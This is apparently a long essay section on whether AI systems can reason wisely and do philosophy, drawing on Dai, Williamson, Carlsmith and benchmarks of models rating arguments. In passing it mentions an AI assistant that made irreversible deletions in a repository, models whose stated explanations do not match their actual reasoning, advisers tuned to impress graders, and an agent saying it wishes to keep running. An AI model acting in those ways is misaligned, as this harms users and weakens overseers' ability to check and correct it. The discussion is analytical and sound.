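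Laine gives a partial answer using the example of manioc, a South American root that is poisonous unless cooks prepare it by a long traditional method. A sceptic might find that boiling seems to work just as well and saves hours of labour. Twenty years later she falls ill, and nobody can trace the illness to her shortcut. Her neighbours can't explain the traditional method either, but they have seen that people who follow tradition tend to do well, which gives them a reason of sorts to follow it. Laine thinks that requiring them to understand the philosophy behind their reasoning as well asks too much.

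The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because understanding how a practice works is different from understanding why it is reasonable to rely on it. Manley's arrow-maker needs only the second. Laine himself says that using inherited results well normally requires good judgement about where they came from and whether they still apply. He also offers tests that rule out catchy but useless ideas. An inherited result is worth using if the people who developed it shared the user's goals, or if the process that selected it rewarded something the user wants, provided that circumstances haven't changed too much.

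So might an AI adviser whose graders rewarded impressive answers, since its intuitions would be the stored results of a search for impressiveness.

Delaney and Manley both worry that people will trust such a system anyway. An intuition is easy to state but hard to justify, so listeners must take it on faith. Delaney contrasts a "Peter Singer AI", which would work out the implications of widely shared moral intuitions step by step, with a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights nobody can verify. He wants the first kind for now, with humans supplying the moral intuitions.

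Ruthenis can reply that people often store wisdom as habits, feelings and cultural norms because working it out takes so much effort, but that with enough effort and computing power somebody could derive it from a good model of the subject. An adviser could then show its derivation. This reply is weaker for new subjects such as machine consciousness, of which the official has no good model. The adviser may also make up the derivation after reaching its answer. According to research that Johnson and colleagues cite, language models' explanations often don't match the process that produced their answers.

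A made-up explanation is harmless if a reader can check every step, as with a proof. But on questions like the official's, a clever system could probably build a respectable case for either side. Delaney's remedy is also limited, because step-by-step reasoning still needs some sense of which considerations are worth pursuing, just as AlphaGo's search needed its networks. Developers can't remove intuition from a capable adviser, but they can try to make the adviser mark which steps rely on it.

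### What a machine would need

Four abilities recur in these accounts, under various names: humility, perspective-taking, noticing a bad frame and fitting the context. Johnson and colleagues are unsure whether training alone can give current language models these abilities, and they compare the attempt to teaching a squirrel to talk. Information flows only forwards through a model each time it produces a fragment of text, which leaves little obvious room for it to examine its own thinking. But a model can write out its reasoning and read it back before continuing, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that models show some planning, such as when choosing rhymes. The squirrel comparison therefore seems too pessimistic, although it is unclear how much of this self-examination is genuine.

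Humility requires an internal signal that rises and falls with the chance of being right, and a habit of responding to a low signal by looking for more evidence, asking for help or declining to answer. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, separates two measures of such a signal. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers. Sensitivity is how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. A system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user spot the mistakes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the evidence on whether language models have effective metacognition is mixed. Both measures require known answers. The official's question has none, so a developer could only train humility on questions that do and hope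 that it carries over. Researchers don't yet know how general the skill is.

Perspective-taking is partly imagination, and a language model can easily describe how the owner, the taxpayers and the agent's defenders might see the case. But all of those views come from the same system. The cardiologist learned something because her colleague had information she lacked. A machine would need to know whose knowledge is missing, and be able to reach those people and change its answer afterwards. It would then have to weigh conflicting interests, and no amount of further information settles how to do that.

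To notice a bad frame, a machine would need to keep track of cases that fit its categories badly and have permission to question the task. Laine fears that AI could make frames harder to overturn. Astronomers who believed that the sun went round the earth had to keep adding corrections to their models, and the laborious calculations gave them a reason to look for something better. An AI system might add such corrections unnoticed, so nobody would become annoyed enough to start again. Chang proposes a separate layer of software that must record three things before a system acts: how far ahead it has counted the consequences, whose interests it has included, and which losses nobody could undo. In the repository, recording the irreversible losses could have stopped the deletions or at least sent them to a person for approval. Chang hasn't yet tested the design, and an assistant could complete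 such a record while still mistaking a swarm of agents for a single agent.

Fitting advice to its context means seeing which features make a case like earlier ones and which set it apart. A machine would need the details of the case, many of which people never write down. It would also need to know why a precedent held, or at least under what conditions, because similar wording is weak evidence that the precedent applies. For example, a rule against deleting tests is good for a working program, but it shouldn't protect a test for a feature the program no longer has. The machine would also need to see what happened after it gave advice. Most advisers learn that a rule has stopped working by watching it fail, but an assistant can't do this if it advises an official on a ruling and never hears about the ruling again.

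## Whether philosophical thinking can be automated

If the Delaware official suspends the agent and keeps its stored state, she can put off deciding whether it has interests. Somebody will have to decide eventually, because a state government with thousands of suspended agents on its servers needs to know whether they are property or prisoners. Whether an agent has interests is a conceptual question, meaning that it has no accessible answer key and no agreed method, although people can still make progress on it through argument.

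Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, doubts that machines will make progress in philosophy as easily as they have in other fields. He explained the difficulty in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In an interview that Forethought published in June 2026, he was still discussing whether AI systems' philosophical competence must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

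### Philosophy without a stopping point

Dai starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. On this definition, a subject stops being philosophy once it has such a method. Physicists in Newton's time called their work natural philosophy, and psychology separated from philosophy in the nineteenth century, when psychologists began running experiments. The questions that remain in philosophy are therefore hard partly by definition.

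People can make some progress on them because they sometimes notice that a case is unlike anything they know, feel confused, and stop to think instead of following habit. One of Dai's examples is whether to extend moral concern to insects or to simple learning algorithms. In 2019 he wrote that machine learning systems extrapolated to such cases almost at random. Language models now do much better, but the official's assistant still gave a confident answer where some confusion would have been appropriate.

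Dai suspects that philosophy may be a fully general way of solving problems, though his only reason is that nobody seems to have shown otherwise. It is also so slow that a person can spend a lifetime on one question without gaining much confidence in an answer, and some questions have stayed open for thousands of years. So people have mostly used philosophy to find faster methods. They worked out how science and logic should proceed, then left the individual problems to scientists and mathematicians. One reader of the post replied that philosophy is good for nothing else, because philosophers can ask questions and pick out manageable parts for a science to answer, but are terrible at answering questions themselves. If so, an automated philosopher might give the official a better question about her agent without telling her whether it has interests.

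In mathematics, a proof ends an argument, perhaps after a round or two of corrections. A philosophical claim survives only if every objection has a reply, and each reply has to survive objections of its own. Dai thinks there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough.

He compares the whole process to a General Turing Machine, an idea he takes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine is an idealised computer that prints its answer and stops. A general one can change what it has already printed. It counts as solving a problem if it makes only a finite number of changes and the last version is correct, even if the machine never stops.

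For example, suppose such a machine has to determine whether a certain program will ever finish. It prints "no" and starts running the program. If the program finishes, the machine changes its answer to "yes". It changes its answer at most once, and the answer it settles on is always right. No ordinary machine can answer this question for every program, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. But while the machine's answer is "no", nobody looking at it can tell whether that answer is final. Dai thinks people are in the same position when they do philosophy. Even if the official's assistant went through every argument ever published about machine minds and answered "no", one new argument might change its answer to "yes".

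### Three parts, of which one is easy to copy

If people depended on a machine like this without understanding how it worked, they could protect it, which for philosophy might mean holding back technological change while people think. They could also train an AI system to imitate it. Dai sees two problems with imitation. Part of the process is hidden in people's heads, and people who don't understand the original can't tell whether the copy will settle on the same answers.

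To make the first problem concrete, he divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas and arguments, and they evaluate the ones already proposed. They also have a hidden state, which changes with everything they read and argue about and affects how they propose and evaluate.

The search for a definition of knowledge involved all three. Many philosophers accepted that knowledge is justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a similar case, a woman glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, yet she doesn't seem to know the time. Philosophers gave up the definition and changed their method, testing each new proposal by looking for beliefs that are true by luck.

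Dai thinks developers might copy the evaluating part by training a model on people's judgements of arguments. A computer could then search for the arguments that score best. He considers the other two parts very hard or impossible to learn from data, since there are few examples of important new ideas and no dataset contains anybody's hidden state. A system with only the evaluator might do well for some time and then go badly wrong. For example, an evaluator trained in 1960 would have kept scoring justified true belief highly.

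His point about new ideas has held up least well, because the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains a new construction. A system can find such ideas without a stock of brilliant examples if something reliably rewards its good attempts. But the system then depends more on its evaluator. A proof checker always applies the same rules, whereas an evaluator of philosophy would be a copy of human taste at one moment, and the hidden state keeps changing that taste.

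To get round the problem of checking the copy, another reader suggested that researchers build successive models of philosophical reasoning and trust them once they kept agreeing with each other and with people who had been given plenty of time to think. Dai answered that all the models might fail on classes of problems that nobody had thought to test because nobody knew they existed. He would prefer to understand philosophy at least as well as people now understand what doing mathematics consists of. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he wrote that he was making little progress towards this alone and that almost nobody else was trying.

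### Is philosophy just another science?

Timothy Williamson, who held Oxford's chair of logic for 23 years, thinks philosophers exaggerate how unusual their subject is. The blog post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) applies his view to AI. If philosophers use much the same methods as other scientists, a system that can use those methods should be able to do philosophy too. And if philosophy advances through thousands of small contributions, without needing a rare genius, many copies of a system can work on small problems at once. The post's author tentatively finds Dai's position more likely, but wanted more people to hear the alternative.

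Williamson's writing supports the claim about methods. In *Armchair Philosophy* (2019), he calls philosophy a science, though not a natural science. He uses "science" to mean any systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence, and in the lecture *Is Philosophy a Science?* he gives mathematics and history as examples of sciences that don't depend on experiments.

Williamson's most detailed comparison is with mathematics. Mathematicians prove theorems from first principles, but can't prove the principles themselves. Bertrand Russell argued in 1907 that people accept these principles because they can see that the consequences are true. This is abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Williamson thinks philosophers can choose theories the same way, by looking for a few simple principles that explain many separate facts.

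For messier subjects, including ethics and human knowledge, Williamson recommends models, which are simplified descriptions that everybody knows are false in detail. A biologist who wonders why species don't have three sexes can invent rules for three-sex reproduction and calculate what goes wrong. Philosophers who study uncertainty use imaginary lotteries in which every buyer knows exactly how many tickets there are. He thinks philosophers underestimate their field's progress because they look for new laws and overlook better models.

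The claim about small contributions may not apply to all of philosophy. Williamson defended such contributions in an interview with Liu, Wen and Ren (2026) in *Foundations and Extensions of Logic*, saying that a subject in perpetual revolution would get nowhere. But he was talking mainly about logic, where he thinks most published papers add a little. He conceded that this may well not be true of other branches, where some papers would have been better left unpublished. In those branches, thousands of AI philosophers working in parallel might mainly produce more such papers. Williamson also accepts, in an essay for *The Philosopher*, that philosophers disagree far more than mathematicians do.

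In the interview he reaches a similar conclusion about AI by a different argument. He wouldn't be confident that AI could never overtake people in philosophy, because people "are not very good at philosophy", which is too difficult for them. He thinks it matters little that brains are made of flesh and computers of circuits. He thinks a system that combined fluent discussion with dependable modules for proofs and mathematical models might already work at the level of a really good philosopher, and he doesn't think this has to be far away. If he is right about human ability, a machine wouldn't have to be very good at philosophy to overtake people, but people would also be poor judges of whether it had.

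Dai replied to the blog post in a comment. Science, he wrote, has a partial formalisation in Solomonoff induction, and mathematics has one in logic and set theory, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. Solomonoff induction is a recipe for ideal prediction. It begins with every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, and gives each one the weight

2^(−n)

where *n* is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The prediction is whatever the programs with most of the total weight predict. After each new observation, the programs that got it wrong drop out. No real computer can follow the recipe in full, but it defines exactly what it would mean to learn from evidence while preferring simple explanations.

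Dai admits that these formalisations are very far from perfect, but he thinks they reflect a much better understanding of science and mathematics than anyone has of philosophy. He thinks this understanding helps people make faster progress in those fields and build AI systems that are good at them. He asks why, if philosophy is just another science, the understanding of it lags so far behind.

Williamson could point out that parts of philosophy already have formal models. Logicians have a precise way to handle sentences such as "John knows that Mary knows that John is unfaithful", and computer scientists and economists now use it. But these models cover only particular topics, and Dai wants an account of philosophical inquiry as a whole.

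Automation probably doesn't require a formal theory of philosophical inquiry, though. Historians have no formal theory of historical inquiry, and few people would expect that to keep AI out of history. Working chemists don't use Solomonoff induction either. AI systems tend to improve fastest where mistakes are easy to expose, so how often philosophical mistakes come to light matters more than whether philosophy counts as a science. Mistakes in logic come to light often, but in ethics or the study of consciousness, an elegant theory can last for centuries without anyone finding out whether it is true. Williamson's view is therefore compatible with a very uneven automation of philosophy, in which the official's question is among the last that AI learns to answer.

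### The argument from human knowledge

A more direct argument for optimism is that people already know many things that nobody can verify. *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives several examples. Stars still exist after they have moved too far away for anyone ever to see them. The universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago complete with false memories. No leprechaun materialised in the blogger's bedroom two minutes ago, made soup and vanished.

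The essay claims that people also know some philosophy, for instance that average utilitarianism is false. According to this theory, one outcome is better than another if the people in it are better off on average. Suppose a million people live in torment, with a wellbeing of −100 each, and someone creates another million people whose lives are almost as bad, at −90. The average rises to −95, so the outcome is better according to the theory, although the only change is that a million more people are suffering terribly. Many philosophers regard cases like this, which they found without experiments, as decisive.

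Evolution never selected for being right about philosophical questions. It made people clever because that helped them survive and reproduce, and the ability to do philosophy came with it. The essay argues that developers can probably copy whatever gives people this ability and, unlike evolution, can aim for it deliberately. The author thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and that such systems would likely at least get closer than people do.

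One reader on Forethought's site objected that the examples depend on evidence after all. People are confident about the distant stars because a well-tested theory of physics implies that nothing special happens at the edge of what is visible from earth. This seems right, and it removes the examples that everybody accepts. The essay's remaining examples are philosophical and much more open to dispute. The argument needs them, because a machine that could only extend tested theories would be doing science rather than philosophy.

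Perhaps people have insight into morality only because moral facts are facts about what people would value after ideal reflection. The essay replies that this couldn't explain knowledge about God or the nature of time, which don't depend on anyone's attitudes. And if moral facts did depend on human attitudes, an AI system could discover them by studying people.

Other critics doubt that a machine without feelings could understand philosophy. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) argues that beauty, value, obligation and virtue "all presume human feelings". It describes AI as software for aggregating statistics and questions how such software could help anyone understand things it can't feel or care about. Bentham's Bulldog takes seriously a milder objection, that a system that has never felt pain might not be able to see what is bad about it. The essay replies that AI systems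 pick up human intuitions from human writing, and that current models already agree that pointless agony is bad. If that isn't enough, it says, developers should build conscious systems to do the moral thinking.

The first reply works better for familiar cases than for new ones. Someone who has never tasted wine can learn from critics which vintages are good, but can do little to judge a new one. The official's agent is a new case because people disagree about whether it feels anything, so there is no settled verdict for a machine to learn. The second reply is close to circular. To build a conscious system on purpose, developers would first have to know which systems are conscious, and this is one of the questions they hoped the machine would answer. The objection itself is strong in ethics and the philosophy of art, but puzzles about probability or the logic of knowledge don't seem to require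 feelings.

The essay also concedes that good reasoning may only make a thinker's beliefs consistent. If two systems start from different intuitions and both reason perfectly, one could end up as an ideal follower of Kant and the other as an ideal utilitarian. The author hopes that very capable systems will start from better intuitions than people, because they should be free of familiar human biases. For example, people care too little about the size of a disaster because they can't picture large numbers.

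This would remove errors that people can already recognise, but it wouldn't show whether an intuition that involves no known bias is true. Evolution gives little reason to trust such intuitions either, because false beliefs about the moral standing of strangers may not have harmed our ancestors the way false beliefs about leopards tended to. The argument from human knowledge is therefore best read as a conditional: if people have reliable philosophical insight, machines can probably have it too. A reader who doubts that people have much of it can accept the argument and still be pessimistic about machines.

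### Human-like philosophy

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), by Joe Carlsmith, does not assume that there is a right answer for a machine to find, as both sides have mostly done so far. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, treats philosophy as a way of extending concepts to new cases. People learn words such as "knowledge" and "honest" from a limited range of situations, and philosophers work out how the words should apply elsewhere. They compare a general principle with their judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems weaker until the two fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. An AI system faces much the same task when a situation is unlike its training data, and Carlsmith expects a world transformed by AI to be full of such situations.

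One of his examples is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Suppose a woman judges that painful experiments on mice can be acceptable, that experiments on babies are wrong, and that experiments on an unwilling adult are wrong even if they lead to a cure. She looks for a principle that fits all three judgements and also settles whether pigs may be used.

| Principle | Verdict on the pigs | Judgement she must give up |
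|---|---|---|
| Nobody may inflict serious suffering on any creature for the benefit of others | Wrong | Painful experiments on mice can be acceptable |
| Only creatures that can reason about their own lives have this protection | Acceptable | Experiments on babies are wrong |
| The right act is whichever leaves the least suffering overall | Acceptable if the cure prevents more suffering than it costs | Experiments on an unwilling adult are wrong even for a cure |

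She can keep all three judgements by protecting only human beings, but then it would be acceptable to torment a visitor from another planet who could talk and beg for mercy. Some people will accept this consequence, while others will take it as a refutation. She could learn from research how much pigs suffer or whether the drug is likely to work, but not which principle to adopt. Two people could share every starting judgement, reason carefully, and still disagree about the pigs. They would also disagree about Delaware's agent, because the rule about suffering protects it only if it can feel, the rule about reasoning might protect it even if it feels nothing, and the rule about human beings excludes it.

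Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend moral practice to pigs. People can still care a great deal about how it is extended, because they want it to follow their own way of reflecting, which they can't describe very well and which may be complicated and peculiar to humans. This is why he writes of "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy. An intelligent species from another planet would probably arrive at the same mathematics as people but might not arrive at the same ethics, so teaching philosophy to a machine may be more like raising a child in a culture than like teaching science.

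### Capability and disposition

Carlsmith distinguishes an AI system's capability to do the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection from its disposition to do only that kind. Developers need both. An anthropologist can learn to predict exactly how the elders of a village will settle a dispute without settling her own disputes that way. Similarly, a very advanced AI system might know how people would extend their ethics to a new case but act on a different extension.

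He expects AI to become capable of philosophy by default, since a system that is better than people at everything will also be better at philosophy. He worries more about the system's disposition. In ethics, developers lack even the delayed feedback that forecasters receive. They can learn what people come to agree on, but people may agree on something false. And if human philosophy is only one of many ways to reflect, a system is less likely to pick it up naturally while learning everything else.

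Automated philosophy needn't be perfect, though. Two people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and both be honest whenever it matters, and Carlsmith thinks the same could be true of a person and a machine. He also points out that people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. A system that avoids obviously terrible acts and can ask for guidance may not need sophisticated philosophy. He makes an exception for contested concepts such as manipulation, where the way a system asks people the question could determine their answer.

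Dai replied within days that the essay understates the difficulty. He imagines AI systems that are better than people at most things but worse at philosophy, or distorted in how they do it, after it is too late to pause. The argument that capability comes by default doesn't rule this out, because it is about systems that already outperform people at everything. Carlsmith acknowledges that timing matters and that developers may need the capability before it would come by default. Dai also fears that a system could look philosophically competent while lacking important parts of what human philosophers do, which is the same worry about the hidden state.

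### Whose philosophy?

Dai also objects to the idea that there is a single human way of doing philosophy. He argues that people disagree so much, even within one tradition and far more across the world, that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everybody else or build systems that somehow reproduce the whole range, perhaps as a compromise. He finds neither option acceptable. A system that reproduced the range faithfully would add to the many conflicting answers the official already has about her agent.

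Carlsmith anticipated part of this. He compares "whose version of philosophy?" with the older question of whose values an AI system should follow, and says that developers must choose some person or group in either case. The comparison doesn't make that choice any easier.

The two men also differ over what the disagreement shows. If a question has a right answer, two traditions that contradict each other on it can't both be right. If it has none, as Carlsmith allows may be true in the case of the pigs, the traditions are just different. Dai's objection then becomes a political one about who may decide for whom, rather than who is mistaken.

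Reflective equilibrium also has critics. One of Carlsmith's readers warned against building it into the definition of the philosophy that AI systems should do, citing among others Peter Singer's 1974 paper on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Singer objected that the method gives weight to people's moral judgements without first asking where they came from, when many may be remnants of old religions or of customs that no longer serve any purpose. A slaveholder in 1800 could have adjusted his principles and judgements until they were consistent and still approved of slavery. A machine that did the same with the judgements of 2026 might preserve today's prejudices.

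The critics would rather start from self-evident moral principles and derive the rest. But somebody has to choose those principles, and Russell found that even the first principles of mathematics weren't self-evident enough to stand without support from their consequences. If mathematicians have to work backwards from cases, moral philosophers probably do too. Russell, however, could test his principles against simple sums that nobody disputes. People dispute many moral judgements, including those about the pigs, so a machine that tests moral principles against human judgements has far fewer undisputed cases to use.

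## How well current AI systems do philosophy and reason wisely

Dai, Williamson and Carlsmith disagree about what machines could eventually do in philosophy. How well machines do philosophy now is hard to measure because nobody can grade the answers as right or wrong. Some researchers have therefore graded the arguments instead. A philosopher who can't say whether people have free will can often say that one argument about it is confused and another raises a serious problem.

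### Scoring arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all 951, and five other people each rated some.

Each critique gets seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality is how much of the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the damage to the position. For example, a critique that attacks claims providing half of a position's support (0.5) and half refutes them (0.5) scores 0.25, so a reader who fully believed the position should now be about 75% confident. The raters also score correctness, clarity, "dead weight" (padding) and whether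 the critique keeps to a single issue. The overall score starts from the estimated damage and goes up for insight or down for errors and muddle.

One of the positions is an argument against the common view that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", that is, a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
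3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows, and both premises look like plain facts about Aunt Dahlia and her opinions. According to one critique, the problem is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what somebody believes, and it could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique is that the second premise implies a moral claim. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

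Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. Its explanation correctly stated that the first premise describes a belief, but then treated the "ought" inside that belief as enough to make the premise a moral claim, and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion after little reasoning. They could prevent some of these mistakes by putting worked examples in the prompt.

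The same confusion could mislead the Delaware official. The owner cites the agent's statement that it wishes to keep running. Anyone can check that the agent produced those words, but whether it wishes for anything is disputed.

### How close the models came

The scores would mean little if the raters couldn't agree on them. Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated 209 of the critiques, and his scores differed from her first scores by an average of 0.139 on a measure that combines the overall score with the separate dimensions. Scores from GPT-5, the best model, differed from hers by 0.208.

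Four raters also scored the same 52 critiques independently and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They were supposed to change a score only if they heard a good reason, not just because others disagreed. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. This is good evidence that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, at least for people who discuss them for that long.

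One of the three large disagreements that remained was over a critique of the claim that people are unfree only if somebody else interferes with them. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose legs the government removed at birth, and suggests that it would be odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree. Raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because some found this intuition more compelling than others did.

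The researchers ranked the models using pairs of critiques of the same position. A model that puts a pair in the same order as Cooper has an error of 0. If it reverses the order, the error is the difference between her two scores, and if it scores the two critiques equally, the error is half that difference. Mistakes therefore count for more when Cooper's scores are further apart. The table shows average errors over 856 pairs.

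| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

When each pair is weighted by the gap between Cooper's scores, random scoring gets half of the comparisons wrong, and GPT-5 got a little under a quarter wrong. The differences among the top three models are too small to be meaningful. All these models date from September 2025 or earlier. Newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would probably do better, since a company's newer models usually beat its older ones on this test.

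Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could judge many pairs correctly just by recognising the style, because the long critiques the researchers wrote are almost always strong and those by models are weak more often than not. The ranking also measures agreement with Cooper alone, so a model with better judgement would lose points where the two disagreed.

The researchers compared ten pairs of models, in which one version writes out a chain of reasoning before answering and the other doesn't. They expected longer reasoning to help, but the reasoning version did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

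If they are right, this counts against the argument from transfer, whose premise is that practice on checkable problems teaches general habits of thought. But for several pairs, including the Claude models, the researchers compared a single fully trained model with its reasoning switched on and off. Those comparisons show that the extra reasoning didn't help with this task, but not whether training on mathematics had already made the model a better judge of arguments.

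### Argument quality and legal philosophy

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) also found that judging arguments is harder for models than other tasks involving arguments. It tested 11 models, again from 2025 or earlier, on 46 tasks drawn from older research. It scored most tasks with F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4.1, the best model, reached 0.664 on tasks about perspective, such as deciding whether a claim supports or opposes a proposal, but at most 0.477 on tasks about quality, such as choosing the better of two arguments. Larger models were only slightly better than smaller ones at judging quality.

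Even models trained to rate arguments as low, medium or high scored no higher than 0.562, perhaps partly because the human ratings were inconsistent. Step-by-step reasoning also had mixed effects here. It improved judgements of quality for nine of the 11 models, but lowered GPT-4.1's score from 0.556 to 0.465 on a group of tasks that included spotting fallacies.

A philosopher also has to understand views she doesn't share. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ten models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, using a benchmark called LePhilBench. Judges who read the same statute can reach different rulings because one follows its exact wording and another its purpose. Three people with legal training read 220 US Supreme Court opinions, half of them dissents, and answered 14 questions about the philosophy behind each one, such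 as whether the justice thinks the Constitution's meaning is fixed or evolves with society.

On average, two of these readers gave the same answer 69% of the time, and the leading models agreed with them almost as often. The models also chose "hard to say" more often on questions that had divided the readers. This is encouraging, because the Delaware official's assistant expressed no such uncertainty, but the result concerns what a text means rather than whether the text is right.

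In a second test, the models had to predict how a judge would answer the main legal question in a case. They received a profile of the judge's philosophy, compiled from earlier opinions, but not the judge's name. Each case appeared twice, once for the judge who wrote the majority opinion and once for the judge who wrote the dissent. Because the two judges gave opposite answers, a model without a profile would be right exactly half the time. With profiles, the models averaged 61.7% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%.

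The profiles clearly helped, but the models still seemed to rely on remembered rulings. Without a profile, they gave the Court's actual answer in 91% of cases, and Zheng and colleagues think they were mostly recalling it. Even with a profile, they predicted dissenters correctly only 41% of the time. A model can also make a correct prediction without any view about whose legal philosophy is better, just as Carlsmith's anthropologist can predict how the village elders will settle a dispute.

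### What philosophers think of AI-written work

In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, a prize-winning entry in the 2024 AI Impacts competition, Noichl argued that language models were better suited to mapping philosophy than to writing it. The models he tried lost track of long arguments and struggled to apply a familiar form of argument to a new subject. When he had several debate one another, they mostly repeated commonplaces.

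However, they were good at sorting large amounts of text. Noichl had GPT-4o read 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI, identify the positions they discussed, and mark whether each author supported or opposed them. In the resulting map of 6,059 positions, supporters and opponents of the Chinese room argument, which holds that running a program is not enough for understanding, appeared in separate clusters. A map like this could show the Delaware official where scholars disagree about machine minds, but not which side is right.

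Noichl was careful not to claim that models would never be able to do certain things. As one example of their weakness, he wrote that they couldn't reliably answer which European countries start with Q (none do). OpenAI's o1-preview, released a few weeks after he wrote the essay, answered correctly.

AI systems have since found original constructions in mathematics, so his doubts about original philosophy need a new test, which the first AI Philosophy Competition should provide. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit up to three essays written mainly by AI with some human guidance, along with a report on how they produced each one. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Kenny Easwaran, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. An excellent winner would show that AI can write good philosophy at least sometimes, with a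 person choosing the topic or the best draft, but not how often it can do so.

Some philosophers wouldn't want to read AI-written essays in a journal. Eric Schwitzgebel, of the University of California, Riverside, argued against publishing them in a July 2026 post, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. He agrees that a good argument is good whoever wrote it, but says readers have little time and need some sign of which texts deserve it before working through them. The fact that an expert wrote a text, he argues, is evidence that its view is worth considering, even if a machine could have produced the same words.

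He thinks an expert's approval of a machine's draft isn't enough, because writers choose words with a sensitivity they aren't fully aware of, while someone agreeing with a finished page will easily accept a word that is only roughly right. One reader of the post said he used to assume that a difficult passage would make sense if he worked at it, but with AI text he no longer knows whether the effort will be worthwhile.

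Schwitzgebel's argument depends on his claim that human experts think better than language models, which another reader disputed. If AI systems became better philosophers than most people, the fact that a machine wrote a paper would be a reason to read it. Better AI couldn't undermine the view in Leiter Reports that philosophy is more like literature than like science. On this view, philosophy expresses the history and outlook of a particular person, so it matters where the ideas come from. That may be a good reason to read Plato, but the Delaware official needs to know whether an argument about her agent is sound, and she can't learn that from the author's outlook.

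Other replies were about journals. Dale Miller argued that publication in a leading journal such as *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. A pseudonymous logician answered that published papers vary greatly, even at top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the subject far more deeply than the referees. Eli Alshanetsky accepted that an expert's choice of words is valuable but doubted that journals could enforce a ban. Without a public way to verify who wrote a paper, editors would have to rely on pledges and suspicion, which would favour authors they already trusted. Software is unlikely to solve this soon, since Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees against using AI detectors, partly because their accuracy is questionable.

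Matthew Braham asked whether anyone would refuse to read an AI proof of the then-unproven Riemann hypothesis, and thought people should be equally willing to read a convincing AI account of consciousness. Patrick Lin replied that philosophical questions usually have no answer that readers can verify, so AI could overwhelm readers with arguments that take far longer to assess than to produce. Braham pointed out that readers can check some philosophical claims, such as Kant's claim that his different statements of the basic moral law are equivalent.

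Easwaran illustrates Lin's worry with an anecdote from someone working at OpenAI, who said he had generated about 1,000 mathematics papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems, but only about ten were worth reading. Mathematicians can at least throw out the incorrect papers first, whereas philosophers given 1,000 AI-written papers on machine consciousness would have to read all of them with equal suspicion.

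### Tests of wise reasoning

Psychologists have tested wisdom in people for decades. The well-known Berlin model treats wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life. A researcher might ask people to think aloud about a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married immediately. Trained raters then score their answers for knowledge and for attention to context, differing values and uncertainty. In other tests, people recall a real conflict and report how they thought about it, such as whether they tried to see the other person's side.

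Published scores for AI systems on these tests are hard to find, so the evidence comes mainly from related tests. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) found that six models averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for people in the original studies. In 2024, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave five chatbots a test of how to behave in social situations, and three did significantly better than the 276 human participants.

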